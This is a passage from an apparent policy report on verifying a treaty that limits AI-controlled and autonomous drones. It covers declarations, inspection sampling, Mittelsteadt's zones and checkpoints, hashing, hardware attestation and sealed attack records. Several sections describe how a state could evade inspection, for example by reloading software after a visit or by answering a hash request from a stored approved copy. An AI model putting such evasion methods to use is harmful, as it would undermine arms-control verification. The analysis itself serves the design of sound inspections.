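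The parties would also have to keep revising what counts as a suitable processor, because engineers keep finding ways to run good models on weaker chips. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) argue that AI inspection procedures in general would need similar revision, because AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months, whereas the chemical weapons procedures of 1997 still largely work.

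### What over-counting would cost

Suppose the treaty allows each party 300 autonomous drones, and one state has 1,000 drones that can run the autonomy software but has installed it on only 200. If only installed software counts, the state may equip another 100. If every drone that can receive the software counts, the state is 700 over the limit and would have to scrap 700 drones or remove their processors. The drones may also need those processors for navigation and last-stage guidance, which the treaty does not aim to restrict. A rival with 1,000 simpler drones that lack processors would not have to scrap or modify any of them.

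Earlier treaties also over-counted. Under START, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear forces, empty silos for the retired American Peacekeeper missile still counted as deployed launchers, according to the US State Department's *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers*. So did 96 submarine launch tubes that could no longer hold a ballistic missile. The United States could end this over-counting by eliminating silos and tubes it no longer used, but the owner of the 800 drones would have to eliminate drones it still uses with pilots.

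Over-counting also gives states less reason for restraint. If all 1,000 drones count as autonomous, a state gains nothing under the treaty by leaving the software off 800 of them. Raising the limit to 1,000 would let the state keep all its drones, but would also let it install the software on all of them.

Negotiators have sometimes accepted a deliberately inaccurate count. New START counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, although a B-52H can carry up to 20 nuclear cruise missiles. A drone treaty might similarly count an upgradable drone as half an autonomous one, giving a total of 600 in the example. But inspectors would then have to distinguish the 200 autonomous drones from the 800 upgradable ones, which the type rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

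A state with many upgradable drones would probably reject a low limit based on hardware. Counting by hardware is more realistic as a way of reporting potential. The state could declare both figures, 200 installed and 1,000 upgradable, and the treaty would limit only the smaller one. Other states would then know how far the force could grow in a few days, even if they doubted the figure of 200.

### Correct declarations and complete ones

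A declaration is correct if the items on it are as the state describes them, and complete if the state has left nothing out. The IAEA checks both, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) uses the same distinction in its proposals on large-scale AI development. In the example, the declaration is correct if exactly the listed 200 drones have the software. It is incomplete if another 500 drones are in a warehouse that the state did not mention.

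Inspectors can check that a declaration is correct by visiting the places it lists. Checking that it is complete is harder because they have to look for things in places nobody has told them about. The IAEA learned this in 1991, when it uncovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq, whose declared sites it had been inspecting. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections of all their peaceful nuclear activities, but for about two decades the agency had in practice concentrated on declared material at declared sites.

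The IAEA already had the legal authority to look beyond the material that states reported, since the negotiators of its model agreement had rejected a proposal to confine inspections to that material. In *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1995), the agency acknowledged that practical constraints had limited its ability to check whether declarations were complete, and that showing the absence of undeclared activities is harder than verifying declared material. Baker finds that this system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities, although the governments involved either abandoned their weapons programmes or were exposed before they had built a bomb.

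The IAEA's board reaffirmed in February 1992 that inspectors must verify completeness as well as correctness. The agency then changed its methods in three main ways:

- It began to assess a state's nuclear programme as a whole, where it had previously evaluated each facility separately.
- It sought more information, including early notice of facility designs and reports on certain imports and exports.
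- It obtained wider access through the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement whose model text the board approved in 1997. Under a protocol, inspectors can visit nearly any location in a state and wipe surfaces for traces of nuclear material.

Baker knows of no major failure where the Additional Protocol applies, but each state decides whether to accept it. For states without a protocol, the IAEA said only that their *declared* material had remained in peaceful use, in its statement for 2006 (reproduced by the Acronym Institute).

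Some of these changes would help with drones. An agency could compare a state's declared drones with its purchases of processors, its factories' output and its units' training. It could also ask to visit an undeclared warehouse. But it could not detect software by swabbing surfaces, as inspectors do for nuclear material. Baker notes that uranium and plutonium are rare and emit radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track. A state can keep any number of copies of an undeclared targeting program on an ordinary computer and delete them all before a visit.

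Counting all upgradable drones would make it easier to check whether a state's declaration is complete, because inspectors would need to find hidden drones, which take up space, but not hidden programs. Finding 500 hidden drones would still be difficult.

Wider access also has to be politically workable. Andersson Sundén and her colleagues' database covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties, and only two-party treaties in it forbid interference with the other side's satellites and similar means of monitoring. A drone treaty with a hundred parties would need an unprecedented clause of this kind or would have to rely on inspectors from an international body. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets one member demand a surprise inspection of another, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports that no member ever has. Andersson Sundén and her colleagues say that states tend not to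 use this right against a violator with a powerful patron. The researchers would prefer automatic triggers that don't require one government to accuse another.

### Sampling a declared stock

Inspectors cannot open every drone in a large fleet, so they would check a random sample. The arithmetic is the same as for captured drones, but here the inspectors choose which drones to examine, so the owner cannot keep the worst ones out of the sample. If *p* is the fraction of drones in violation, inspectors who check *n* drones will find at least one violation with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

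If 5 percent of a stock is in violation, the chance that 45 inspections find at least one violation is 1 − 0.95⁴⁵, or about 90 percent. In the example, if 40 of the 800 drones declared to have no targeting software secretly had it, checking 45 would very probably expose at least one.

This assumes that every inspection is conclusive. If an inspector who examines a violating drone recognises the violation only one time in five, each inspection has a 0.05 × 0.2, or 1 percent, chance of finding a violation. The chance of finding at least one in 45 inspections is then 1 − 0.99⁴⁵, or about 36 percent. Restoring the 90 percent chance would take 230 inspections.

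Even 36 percent may be too optimistic, because the calculation treats failures as independent. If all 40 drones hide their software in the same way, an inspection method that fails on one will probably fail on all. In the extreme case, the method works either on all of the drones or on none, with a one-in-five chance that it works. The probability of finding a violation is then a fifth of 90 percent, or 18 percent, and more inspections could not raise it above 20 percent. A second inspection method would be a better use of money than a larger sample.

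Unreliable inspections are more likely to detect large violations than small ones, and large violations matter most under Nitze's standard. If a fifth of the stock violated the treaty, and each inspection of a violating weapon had an independent one-in-five chance of recognizing the violation, 45 inspections would find at least one violation about 84 percent of the time.

A software update sent after an inspection can make the result out of date. Suppose inspectors check 45 drones from a fleet of 800 on Monday and find no targeting software, because none of the 800 has it. If the owner loads the software onto all 800 on Tuesday, Monday's result no longer describes the fleet, and checking every drone on Monday would not have helped. A sample of missiles stays informative for longer because changing many missiles takes time and visible work.

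Baker lists short-notice inspections among the measures that stop a state from removing evidence before inspectors arrive. They could catch an owner who keeps the software on the drones in peacetime and needs a day to remove it, but not one who plans to load it just before a war, because until then the drones are as declared. That plan would break the rules only if they also counted software available for loading.

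### Reasons to declare too little or too much

A state would most obviously under-declare its weapons to keep more than the treaty allows, but it may also want to surprise an enemy or avoid criticism at home. Iraq under-declared after the Gulf War, when a United Nations resolution required it to declare its nuclear material. In a 1991 record of the IAEA's board, the British governor called Iraq's first two declarations "seriously deficient" and accused its authorities of a concerted campaign to mislead the agency about the scope of its nuclear programme.

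Over-declaring can be attractive too. A state that lists all 1,000 of its drones as autonomous cannot be accused of hiding 800 of them, and its enemies may be more cautious if they think every drone can attack through jamming. It also gains if the treaty requires percentage cuts. If each party must halve its autonomous drones, a state that has 200 may keep 100 if it declares truthfully, but 500 if it declares 1,000. A fixed ceiling discourages over-declaring, because every extra drone on the list uses up part of the allowance. A ban makes it pointless, since the state would have to give up whatever it listed.

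Inspectors would have trouble catching a state that declared more AI-controlled weapons than it had. Before an inspection, the state could load the AI software onto drones that had never carried it.

An honest state also has a reason to object to detailed declarations. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) observes that transparency that would reassure a rival may also reveal weaknesses in one's own forces. An enemy that knows which drones depend on a pilot can plan to jam those, and prepare decoys and camouflage against the ones that choose their own targets. If the declaration also lists bases, the enemy knows where to expect each kind and which depot to bomb first.

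The United States and the Soviet Union disclosed the locations of their nuclear bases to each other, so states can accept revealing a lot about their forces. But a drone may become much easier to stop if the enemy learns whether jamming will work against it, whereas knowing a missile's type and base does not make it much easier to stop.

States could reveal less by declaring only national totals for each type, but a bare total is the easiest kind of declaration to falsify. A better compromise would be a list that the owner fixes in advance but mostly keeps secret. For each serial number, the owner would write down whether the drone has targeting software, add a long random number, and give inspectors a cryptographic hash of the result. The random number prevents anyone from working out the entry by hashing both possible answers. Inspectors would then pick drones at random, and the owner would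 reveal only those entries, which it could no longer alter without changing the hash. If inspectors picked 45 of 1,000 drones, an enemy would learn the status of only those 45. Inspectors would still have to determine whether each drone they picked matched its entry.

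## Inspecting a declared weapon for AI control

Suppose inspectors pick a drone declared to have no targeting software. The most direct check would be to read all the code on board, but few armies would allow this. It also might not settle the question, because nobody can tell what a trained model does just by reading it. Researchers are trying to work this out by studying models' internals, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that the methods cannot yet provide evidence that AI experts in general would accept.

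Mittelsteadt's 2021 report was the first detailed proposal for inspecting the weapon itself. A hidden program can fire a weapon only if it can send a command to the part that releases the weapon, so inspectors can leave most of the drone closed if they can establish which parts can send that command. Mittelsteadt therefore rejected the usual assumption that inspectors must examine every part in case one they skip hides a program that controls the weapon.

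### Opening only the parts that release force

Mittelsteadt divides a weapon into verification zones and quarantine zones. The owner opens a verification zone so that inspectors can examine its hardware or code and trace where its commands come from. A quarantine zone stays closed, and inspectors must assume that it contains AI even if the owner denies it. The operating system, which coordinates the other programs and is usually secret, would normally stay closed, as would parts irrelevant to AI control, such as fuel management.

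Inspectors can certify the weapon if the part that releases it can receive commands only from an open part that they have traced back to a person. They cannot certify it if the releasing part can receive commands from a quarantine zone, because AI might have sent those commands.

Wiring is the simplest way to separate the zones, because a computer with no connection to the bomb release cannot operate it. Where the parts have to communicate, Mittelsteadt proposes a verification checkpoint, a short program that screens every command to the release and passes on only those from approved sources. Its code would be far shorter than the drone's full software, so an inspector could probably understand it. What he calls a "centaur checkpoint" would let a navigation AI supply target coordinates but block any fire command from it.

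Inspectors under this scheme only have to find the person controlling the weapon, so they do not need to detect or define AI. However, the scheme cannot distinguish a weapon controlled by AI from one controlled by conventional software. The Harpy, which needs no trained model to attack a radar, would fail inspection in the same way as the V2U. That result suits a treaty on autonomous weapons. Under a treaty limited to AI-controlled weapons, the Harpy's owner would also have to let inspectors examine its target-selection software to show that it contains nothing machine-learned.

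Mittelsteadt accepts that many existing weapons are too interconnected to divide in this way and that a checkpoint might slow a weapon down. He expects states to introduce the design gradually as they replace older systems. He also assumes that engineers will keep their most secret technology out of the parts they know inspectors will see.

No government appears to have fitted such a checkpoint to a weapon for inspectors to examine, and there is little published criticism of this particular scheme, though there is more of software inspection in general. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, calls it "virtually impossible" to confirm in advance that an uncrewed weapon cannot attack autonomously. He argues that armed forces would consider software inspection much too intrusive, and that an owner could quickly load a different version afterwards. Mittelsteadt's zones address the objection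 about intrusion, but they do not by themselves address later software changes.

### A drone inspection, step by step

Consider a reusable drone that drops a bomb and flies home. Mittelsteadt describes how inspectors would open the weapon-release subsystem and trace its inputs. With some engineering details filled in, a visit might go like this:

1. The owner provides a plan of the drone's electronics. The bomb release, the checkpoint and the command receiver are verification zones. The camera, navigation, flight control and operating system are quarantine zones.
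2. Inspectors open the casing around the release and follow every wire that could trigger it. One connection missing from the plan would be enough to bypass the checkpoint.
3. They read the checkpoint's code. It should accept a command to fire only if the command arrives from the receiver with a valid digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. It should discard everything else.
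4. They follow the approved route back to the pilot's console on the ground, where they check that pressing the trigger is the only way to make the console sign a command.
5. With a dummy bomb fitted, they ask the owner to send commands to fire from the navigation computer. The release should not open.
6. They record a hash of the checkpoint's code, to compare on a later visit.

The fourth step matters because a checkpoint only checks keys, and any person or program with the right key can use it. If the console runs a program that can sign commands by itself, the drone will pass its inspection while a computer on the ground decides when to bomb. The console therefore has to be a verification zone too. Even then, the owner might keep a copy of the key on a computer elsewhere. Engineers can reduce that risk by creating the key inside a chip that never releases it, but inspectors would then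 have to trust the chip.

The scheme works less well for the small drones in most of the examples so far, which destroy themselves when they hit something. On a reusable drone, releasing the bomb is a separate event from steering. On a one-way drone with a contact fuse, the pilot may arm the charge a minute before impact, and after that the drone attacks whatever it flies into, so whoever or whatever steers it controls the weapon. If flight control stays in a quarantine zone, the checkpoint will have confirmed only that a person armed the charge.

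The owner could also open the flight control software to inspectors, but that software is probably among the things it most wants to hide. Alternatively, the drone could have a checkpoint that disarms the charge unless the pilot keeps a switch pressed until impact. This would work over a fibre-optic cable, but armies would refuse it for drones flown by radio, because an enemy could make them all harmless by jamming the link.

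### When software picks the target and a person presses the button

Suppose the reusable drone passes every step. On its next mission, recognition software in a quarantine zone classifies one of six vehicles in the camera image as a missile launcher and draws a red box around it. The pilot sees the box and presses the trigger, the console signs the command, the checkpoint accepts it, and the drone drops the bomb.

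The inspection result is accurate, because the command did come from a person. But machine-learned software determined which vehicle the bomb hit, so the drone is an AI-controlled weapon by the definition used here. Under the Geneva characterisation it is probably not a LAWS, because the pilot's approval is an intervention. Two treaties could therefore classify the same drone differently even with identical inspection results.

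An accurate certificate for it would be narrow:

> On the day of the visit, only the trigger on the inspected console could send a fire command to this drone's bomb release.

The certificate is still worth having because the owner of a piloted drone has to prove that it cannot attack by itself, and tracing every route to the release is one of the few ways to do that. But the certificate would not establish that a person chose the target, that the pilot had time to question the red box, or that the drone contains no AI. It also would not cover other drones of the same type, which inspectors would check by sampling.

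*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann 2013), a working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, noted that American policy requires an operator to "select" the target but does not explain what selecting involves. The operator might have to move a cursor to the target, or it might be enough to say "Go" when the machine shows only one.

Their own standard requires the commander to have enough information to tell combatants from civilians without relying on machine assessment, target recognition or any processing of the raw data. If the display is ambiguous, for example because it shows several possible targets, the operator might have to take one unmistakable action to select a target and another to attack it.

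Inspectors could check part of this standard by extending the verification zone to the video. If the camera's picture travelled to the console only through open parts, inspectors could confirm that no software had added boxes to it or removed anything from it. But the ban on processing is unworkable if taken literally, because any digital camera compresses its images before sending them. It would also deny pilots the highlighting that many armies now consider useful.

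A less drastic rule would require the pilot to mark a point on the picture and would make that point part of the signed command. The checkpoint would then block the bomb's release if the aiming system pointed anywhere else. This would prevent software from showing the pilot one vehicle and hitting another, but the pilot could still mark whatever the software suggested. An inspector cannot learn from a parked drone how much thought its pilots will give to those suggestions, no matter which parts the owner opens.

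### Looking for AI chips

If states won't let inspectors read their software, inspectors could examine the hardware instead. Mittelsteadt proposes checking whether a weapon, or just the subsystem that releases force, contains a chip designed to run trained models. These AI chips do many small calculations at once, use less precise numbers to save time, and keep memory close to the processor. If the release subsystem has no AI chip and no connection to a part that might have one, AI probably does not control it. He regards the method as a first pass to identify weapons that need closer inspection.

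The method assumes that weapons with AI will have AI chips and that other weapons won't. To support this, Mittelsteadt cited a January 2019 forecast by the consultancy McKinsey. According to his summary, 70 percent of the chips in AI systems would be application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), chips built for one kind of job, within five years. He concluded that inspectors would soon be able to identify most weapons with AI by their chips.

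The five years are over, whether one counts from 2019 or from 2021, but armies don't publish the figures that would show whether the 70 percent forecast came true for weapons. Specialised AI circuits have spread, and many new phones and laptops have them on the same piece of silicon as the ordinary processor. This makes the circuits less useful to inspectors, because a drone maker who buys a commercial chip to handle video may get them without ever using them. The best-known military examples don't match the forecast. The Jetson Orin modules that Ukrainian intelligence reported in the V2U and the C-71 missile are built around graphics processors, which can do many jobs besides AI.

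The other half of the assumption, that a weapon without an AI chip is not autonomous, is even weaker for small drones. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, accepts that an AI chip does not prove autonomy but argues that its absence would be "strong evidence" that a weapon has no autonomous capability. That claim is too strong. If a compact recognition model needs 9 billion calculations per image and an ordinary processor performs 45 billion a second, the drone can examine five images a second. A lorry travelling at 50 kilometres an hour moves less than three metres between images, so the software could follow it fairly easily. Mittelsteadt himself warned that ordinary processors may be enough for small drones.

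Some autonomous weapons also need no AI. Kallenborn himself mentions hobbyists who have built paintball guns that aim and fire by themselves, and says that building a simple autonomous weapon takes only basic programming skills. Such a gun probably wouldn't need an AI chip.

Mittelsteadt's inference is sounder for large, fast systems. He argues that an expensive autonomous aircraft has to react so quickly that its owner would be foolish to leave out the best available processor. But as models become more efficient, even these aircraft need less processing power.

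Inspectors would do better to check whether a part could hold a trained model at all. A bomb-release chip with a few kilobytes of memory has no room for a model that recognises vehicles, whatever its maker calls it. This test works for very simple subsystems but not for a drone's main computer, so it would complement the zones rather than replace them. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the chip matches its label, since chips are easy to mislabel.

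### Keeping a certificate valid after the visit

An owner can change a drone's software as soon as the inspectors leave. Mittelsteadt's main remedy is the cryptographic hash that inspectors took in the last step of the visit. In his example, a common hash function turns the 39,808 words of the King James Book of Genesis into a 64-character code. The same text always gives the same code, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody can work back from the code to the text, and finding a second text with the same code would take impractically long.

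Inspectors can keep the hash of a program without keeping the program. If the hash is different at a later visit, someone has changed the code. If inspectors hash only the verification zone, the owner can update navigation and any other code outside it without causing a mismatch.

A matching hash shows only that a file has not changed. Suppose an inspector hashes a closed file in January and gets the same result in April. The file may have contained an instruction from the start to accept commands from the navigation computer after 1 March. The drone would then behave differently in April, even though the hash still matched. A hash is therefore useful only for code that somebody trustworthy has read.

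A drone could also store two programs, hashing the approved one when inspectors ask and running the other in flight. It could even store the expected hash and return it on request. Inspectors can prevent this by sending a new random number each time and requiring a hash of the number and the file together, but the drone can still compute this from its copy of the approved file. A stronger method is to fill all unused memory with random data and hash the whole memory, which leaves no space for a second program. That works only if the inspectors know how much memory the drone has and can be sure that no other computer is calculating the hash for it.

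Mittelsteadt suggests checking a weapon's code between visits, using a device on the weapon that periodically hashes the code and sends the result to an observer. The observer would learn of a change sooner, but Lamberth and Scharre warn that if a state improved its software just before a conflict, the alert might lead other states to conclude that it was breaking the treaty. Regular transmissions may also reveal a drone's position, so armies would probably accept them only from drones in storage.

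As an alternative, Mittelsteadt considers scrambling the code so that inspectors could keep a working copy they could not understand and later compare it with the installed version. He reports an American defence research agency's estimate that an expert could undo the best scrambling of the time in about a day, and he thinks hashing is more secure.

Mittelsteadt's most unusual proposal is to monitor the faint radio waves that a computer gives off as it works. Without reading any code, a sensor fixed to the drone would learn the patterns that the approved software produces and raise an alarm at any unfamiliar one. He cites research, funded by the same agency, in which a similar method detected malicious software more than 99 percent of the time.

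Unlike a hash, this method responds to what the processor is doing, so it could detect a second program even if the approved file was intact. But Mittelsteadt acknowledges that ageing chips, power lines and radar jammers all alter the signal. A trained model's emissions may also vary with its input. Even with a high detection rate, false alarms would be a problem. If a sensor wrongly reported one drone in a hundred each day, a fleet of 800 would produce eight false alarms a day, and inspectors would soon stop responding. The sensor would also do little to deter an owner who planned to use a forbidden mode only in war if it first detected that mode minutes before the drone exploded.

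The most practical way to protect a checkpoint may be to fix the approved code in hardware, an option Lamberth and Scharre mention. A software update cannot change a checkpoint in read-only memory, so an owner who wanted to remove it would have to open each drone and replace a chip. If that took half an hour, converting 800 drones would take 400 hours, or a week for ten technicians, while copying a file onto the same fleet might take an afternoon. An army with a hundred technicians could still replace the chips in half a day, so the gain in warning time is modest, but a later inspection could find physical evidence of the replacement. The disadvantage is that the owner would also have to replace the chips to fix a mistake in the checkpoint.

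### Proving which program is running

Hardware attestation partly solves the problem of the second program. The chip has a built-in secret key and a small start-up program that nobody can alter. When the chip starts, this program hashes the software it is about to run and signs the hash with the key. Anyone who trusts the chip's maker can then check that a particular program started on a particular chip. Keeping a spare copy in storage no longer helps a cheater, because the signed hash comes from the software the chip actually loads.

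Most research on using attestation in treaties concerns data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* covers facilities that use thousands of AI chips for months. It notes that some security features of this kind are already common, but lists unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges, including suppliers that one side does not trust. A government that made the chips could keep copies of the keys and use them to sign anything. The paper proposes backing up the chips with separate devices that both sides have vetted, such as power meters and taps on the cables between chips. According to the paper, cheats will probably be able to get around all these technical safeguards until there is substantial further progress.

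*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) briefly suggests that a drone could carry a special chip that verifies claims about its configuration, such as which limits on behaviour its programmers have included. The report acknowledges that this is speculative and that it would be difficult to prove the chip is really integrated into the weapon.

Mittelsteadt's inspectors have the same problem with wires. A chip can correctly report that it is running the approved software while a different processor, connected to the same camera and controls, flies the drone. Attestation also cannot establish where a model's output goes, so the signature would be the same whether the model only drew boxes for a pilot or steered the drone. Inspectors would therefore need to confirm the connections physically, and attestation would be most useful afterwards, for confirming that the checkpoint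 had not changed.

An owner might also install an approved update, report it, and then secretly return to the earlier version, according to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025). Chips can prevent this by refusing to load older versions. But a chip designed only for verification cannot force its owner to keep reporting, so a state could stop at any time.

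The report argues that this may make an agreement more stable. If one side stops, the other learns of it and can immediately do the same, so neither gains much of a lead. If chips enforced the rules instead, a state that had secretly learned to defeat them would have more time before its rival could catch up. The argument assumes that neither side could win a decisive advantage in the first few hours, which the report finds reasonable for large-scale AI development. The assumption is less safe for drones, since a surprise attack by thousands of them could be over before anyone had reinstalled anything.

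### Sealed records of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann had concluded in 2013 that nobody could verify the absence of an autonomous option in software. They proposed checking afterwards whether a person had controlled each attack. Altmann set out a fuller version in 2024. For an attack with a remotely operated weapon, it would work as follows:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander. The weapon separately records when it fired.
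2. A device computes a hash of the station's record and stores it with the time. The inventors call the device a "glass box", because its design is open to everyone.
3. The station sends this code to a second glass box on the weapon. Its arrival shows that the two were in contact, and the time on it must be earlier than the time of firing.
4. The state keeps the recordings. An international organisation periodically collects only the codes.
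5. Months later, when the information no longer matters to the fighting, the organisation asks for the recordings of certain attacks and checks them against the codes.

The organisation could choose attacks at random or because something looked suspicious. Altmann's examples of suspicious signs are reactions that seem too fast for a person and a swarm that splits into more independent groups than the available operators could control.

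In the case of the red box, an investigator could use these records to check whether the pilot compared the six vehicles or simply accepted the software's choice. Certifying a parked drone can't reveal this. If the recordings showed a pilot approving 40 boxes in two minutes, a treaty body could reasonably question whether a person had selected the targets.

Like any hash, the seal proves that nobody altered the recording afterwards, but not that the recording was true. A state might stage the scene, but it would have to do so before the weapon fired, using the actual view of the target. That is hard to do convincingly for thousands of attacks, and it would be easier to use drones without glass boxes or to switch the boxes off.

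Gubrud and Altmann wanted every remotely operated weapon registered, which would at least make it possible to count them. Suppose an army registers 500 one-way drones, produces sealed records of 300 attacks and still has 120 drones in storage. Some of the 80 missing drones may have attacked autonomously, but jamming and crashes could account for all of them, and in a war like Ukraine's they often would.

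A drone that destroys itself in an attack also destroys the glass box on board. Altmann proposes that the drone send its information to the control station just before the attack, and that the station compute both codes. If jamming cuts the link a few hundred metres from the target, the record will show that the pilot locked onto a vehicle but not whether the drone then hit that vehicle or another. Altmann says that rules for such weapons still need to be developed, and that researchers should systematically study possible methods of cheating.

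He expects the extra cost to be negligible compared with that of developing and maintaining the weapons. This is plausible for large armed drones, whose operators routinely record their attacks anyway. It is less obvious for disposable drones, of which Russia and Ukraine have each built and fielded more than a million, according to Kallenborn. One control station can serve many drones, so putting the main equipment there would reduce the cost. The codes need little storage, and a million of them would fit in about 32 megabytes.

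More seriously, a state at war might refuse to hand over recordings that could incriminate its soldiers. Altmann regards political will as the main problem. If the treaty treated refusal as a breach, a refusal would show that the state had something to hide, but the organisation would not know whether that was AI control or something else, such as an unlawful strike by a human pilot.

### What inspections would give away

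An inspector who learns enough to certify a weapon may also learn how to defeat it. The checkpoint's code would show how a drone recognises a valid command, and an enemy who found a mistake in the code might be able to block or forge commands to fire. The wiring plan would show which parts to disrupt. Mittelsteadt concedes that more openness brings more risk of hacking, and suggests that states may have to accept this risk to have the agreement.

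Türkiye said on the record in September 2026 that the agreed text must not require states to share source code or training data. According to the United Nations transcript, it added that the report should not affect legitimate research, development and industrial activities. A state could still open its code voluntarily, but the statement suggests that a compulsory version of Mittelsteadt's scheme, which would require inspectors to read code in the verification zones, would meet opposition.

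Inspectors can examine chips, collect hashes and monitor emissions without source code, so these methods would not directly conflict with Türkiye's position. But inspectors learn very little from the hash of a program none of them has read, and an emission sensor can only compare a drone with its own earlier behaviour. Sealed records also reveal no code, but they reveal tactics, so Altmann would delay their release.

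Inspection results that look harmless individually can reveal sensitive information together. Daley warns that a series of simple reports on large AI training runs may expose the rhythm of a laboratory's work when rivals combine it with other information. Similarly, if the hashes for a whole drone fleet changed in one week, a rival would know that the army had issued new software, and might guess that an offensive was coming.

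Daley describes a cycle that can develop when a state fears spying. The state restricts access, the restriction leaves more doubt about its compliance, and critics in other countries use the doubt to demand more access. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered to allow three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections would have helped distinguish underground tests from earthquakes, but they could also have been used for spying. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

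The usual reply to the secrecy objection is to limit what inspectors can see and have both sides build the equipment together. Daley wants monitoring systems that separate information about compliance from all other information, and that let the inspected state check what information has left its territory. For a drone, a reading device could plug into the checkpoint, compare its code with the approved version and show only a green or red light. The host would worry that the device was copying secrets, and the inspectors would worry that the host had rigged it. To address both worries, the two sides could jointly build 20 identical devices, use one that the inspectors picked at random, and let each side take others apart to check them.

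Experts from several countries could also design the checkpoint together and publish one standard version. Inspectors would then not have to see any state's proprietary code, which would answer much of Türkiye's objection. Publishing the design would not necessarily make the checkpoint easier to defeat, because good digital signatures depend on a secret key and remain secure when everyone knows the method. Inspectors would still need to follow the wires around the checkpoint, which would expose some of the weapon's hardware. States with advanced drones would probably find this easier to accept than a search through their software, but it would still be a large concession for weapons they expect to use.

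Altmann points to two precedents for developing such tools before a treaty exists: the cooperation between Britain and Norway on nuclear verification, and the larger international partnership that studies how inspectors could verify nuclear disarmament. Baker concludes from the nuclear record that the problems of verifying large-scale AI development could become manageable, provided that states first develop secure and affordable ways to check hardware without exposing secrets. Experts spent two decades preparing the monitoring system for the later, complete nuclear test ban. Daley argues that AI needs much shorter cycles, perhaps starting with unofficial exercises. A checkpoint for one kind of small drone would be a reasonable first project, because engineers from rival countries could build it on a commercial airframe and try to break it without showing one another a real weapon.

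## Certifying how a declared autonomous weapon will behave

Mittelsteadt's zones and checkpoints help inspectors establish whether a person commands a weapon to fire, so they are of little use for a weapon whose owner has already declared it autonomous. The owner of a Harpy, for example, doesn't dispute that software chooses which radar it attacks. If a treaty allowed this under certain conditions, as it might, other states would want a certificate that the weapon keeps to those conditions.

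Certifying how an autonomous weapon will behave requires predicting its future behaviour. Inspectors can trace every wire to a bomb release to learn who or what can open it, but they cannot learn this way which objects a drone will attack once its software is allowed to choose. That depends on how the software responds to scenes it has not yet encountered.

### The operating limits in the Geneva text

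The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS contained most of the conditions that a certificate could cover. Under that draft, states should:

- limit the types of target, the duration, the geographical area and the number of engagements that a weapon can undertake autonomously
- ensure that the weapon cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during the mission
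- ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself
- keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

Delegates reworked this list in the last week of the talks, and it ended up in paragraph 36. Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged states to keep the limit on the number of engagements, but the chair, In den Bosch, left it out of a proposal. In the United Nations transcript of the debate, the ICRC, Norway and Nigeria asked him to restore it. Norway accepted that the broader phrase "scale of operation" already covers the number of engagements, so the limit applies even if the text does not name it.

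The dispute over mission parameters matters more for certification. In den Bosch's proposal barred any change to a weapon's mission parameters that a human had not made or authorised. Israel wanted to bar only changes that would violate humanitarian law, because lawful updates might occur within preset constraints without human involvement. Inspectors can test whether a drone accepts a new target list without a person's approval, but not whether an unspecified future change would be illegal. A clause on mission parameters was still in the text on the last day. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye understood it to allow autonomous functions within parameters a person had already authorised.

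Delegates also disagreed about whether the measures are compulsory. The ICRC said that all of them are required, even if the details vary by case. Israel called them practical tools for particular circumstances, and Canada did not regard them as cumulative obligations. Norway praised the chair's opening words for making the measures neither mandatory nor optional. This wording helped the group reach consensus, but an inspector could hardly fail a drone for lacking a timer if its owner was free to choose other measures.

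The ICRC pointed out that the text sets no maximum area or time, and that some clauses require only that a user *can* impose a limit, not that the user always does. A treaty could fill both gaps by having each state declare limits for each type of weapon, such as 15 minutes, 25 kilometres and one attack. Inspectors could then check whether the weapon enforces those limits whatever its operator wants.

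### Limits that simple code can enforce

Some of these limits need only a few lines of ordinary code or a simple circuit, while others depend on what a trained model recognises.

| Limit | Simple mechanism | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Timer that disarms the charge | An accurate clock |
| Area | Comparison of the drone's position with a stored boundary | Knowing the position despite jamming |
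| Number of engagements | Counter on the weapon release | An agreed meaning of "engagement" |
| No change of mission parameters | Settings that only a person's digital signature can alter | Keeping the signing key away from other software |
| Deactivation | Off command, with a timer as backup | A radio link, for the off command |
| Target types | List of permitted classes | A trained model's recognition of each object |
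| Military objects only | None | Recognition, and knowledge of how people are using the object |

Inspectors could read the code that enforces the first five limits and test it. For example, they might set the timer to ten minutes, wait, and check that the charge disarms. The owner could put all of this code in the checkpoint that screens commands to the weapon release, so that the rest of the software could stay closed to inspectors.

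Area is the least reliable of the five, because a drone that loses satellite navigation may have to navigate by camera, perhaps using a trained model. A timer is a crude substitute, because without a tailwind, a drone that flies at 100 kilometres an hour can get at most 25 kilometres from its launch point in 15 minutes.

Counting engagements is easy for a single drone that destroys itself when it attacks, but harder for a group. An operator who launches 20 such drones has authorised up to 20 attacks. If the treaty allows only five, the drones have to signal one another when they attack, and jamming may block those signals. Arming only five drones would be safer.

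According to Firlej and Taeihagh, the American directive of 2012 added that a weapon should break off or ask for further input if it cannot complete an engagement in line with its operator's intentions. A programmer can implement this by making the drone stop whenever its confidence in a target falls below 80 percent. But the confidence score comes from the trained model, which may identify a bus as a tank with 95 percent confidence, in which case the drone would not stop.

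### Why reading a model does not settle what it will attack

Suppose a treaty lets a drone attack only tanks. Anyone can check that "tank" is the only entry on the drone's list of permitted targets, but the trained model determines which objects are labeled as tanks.

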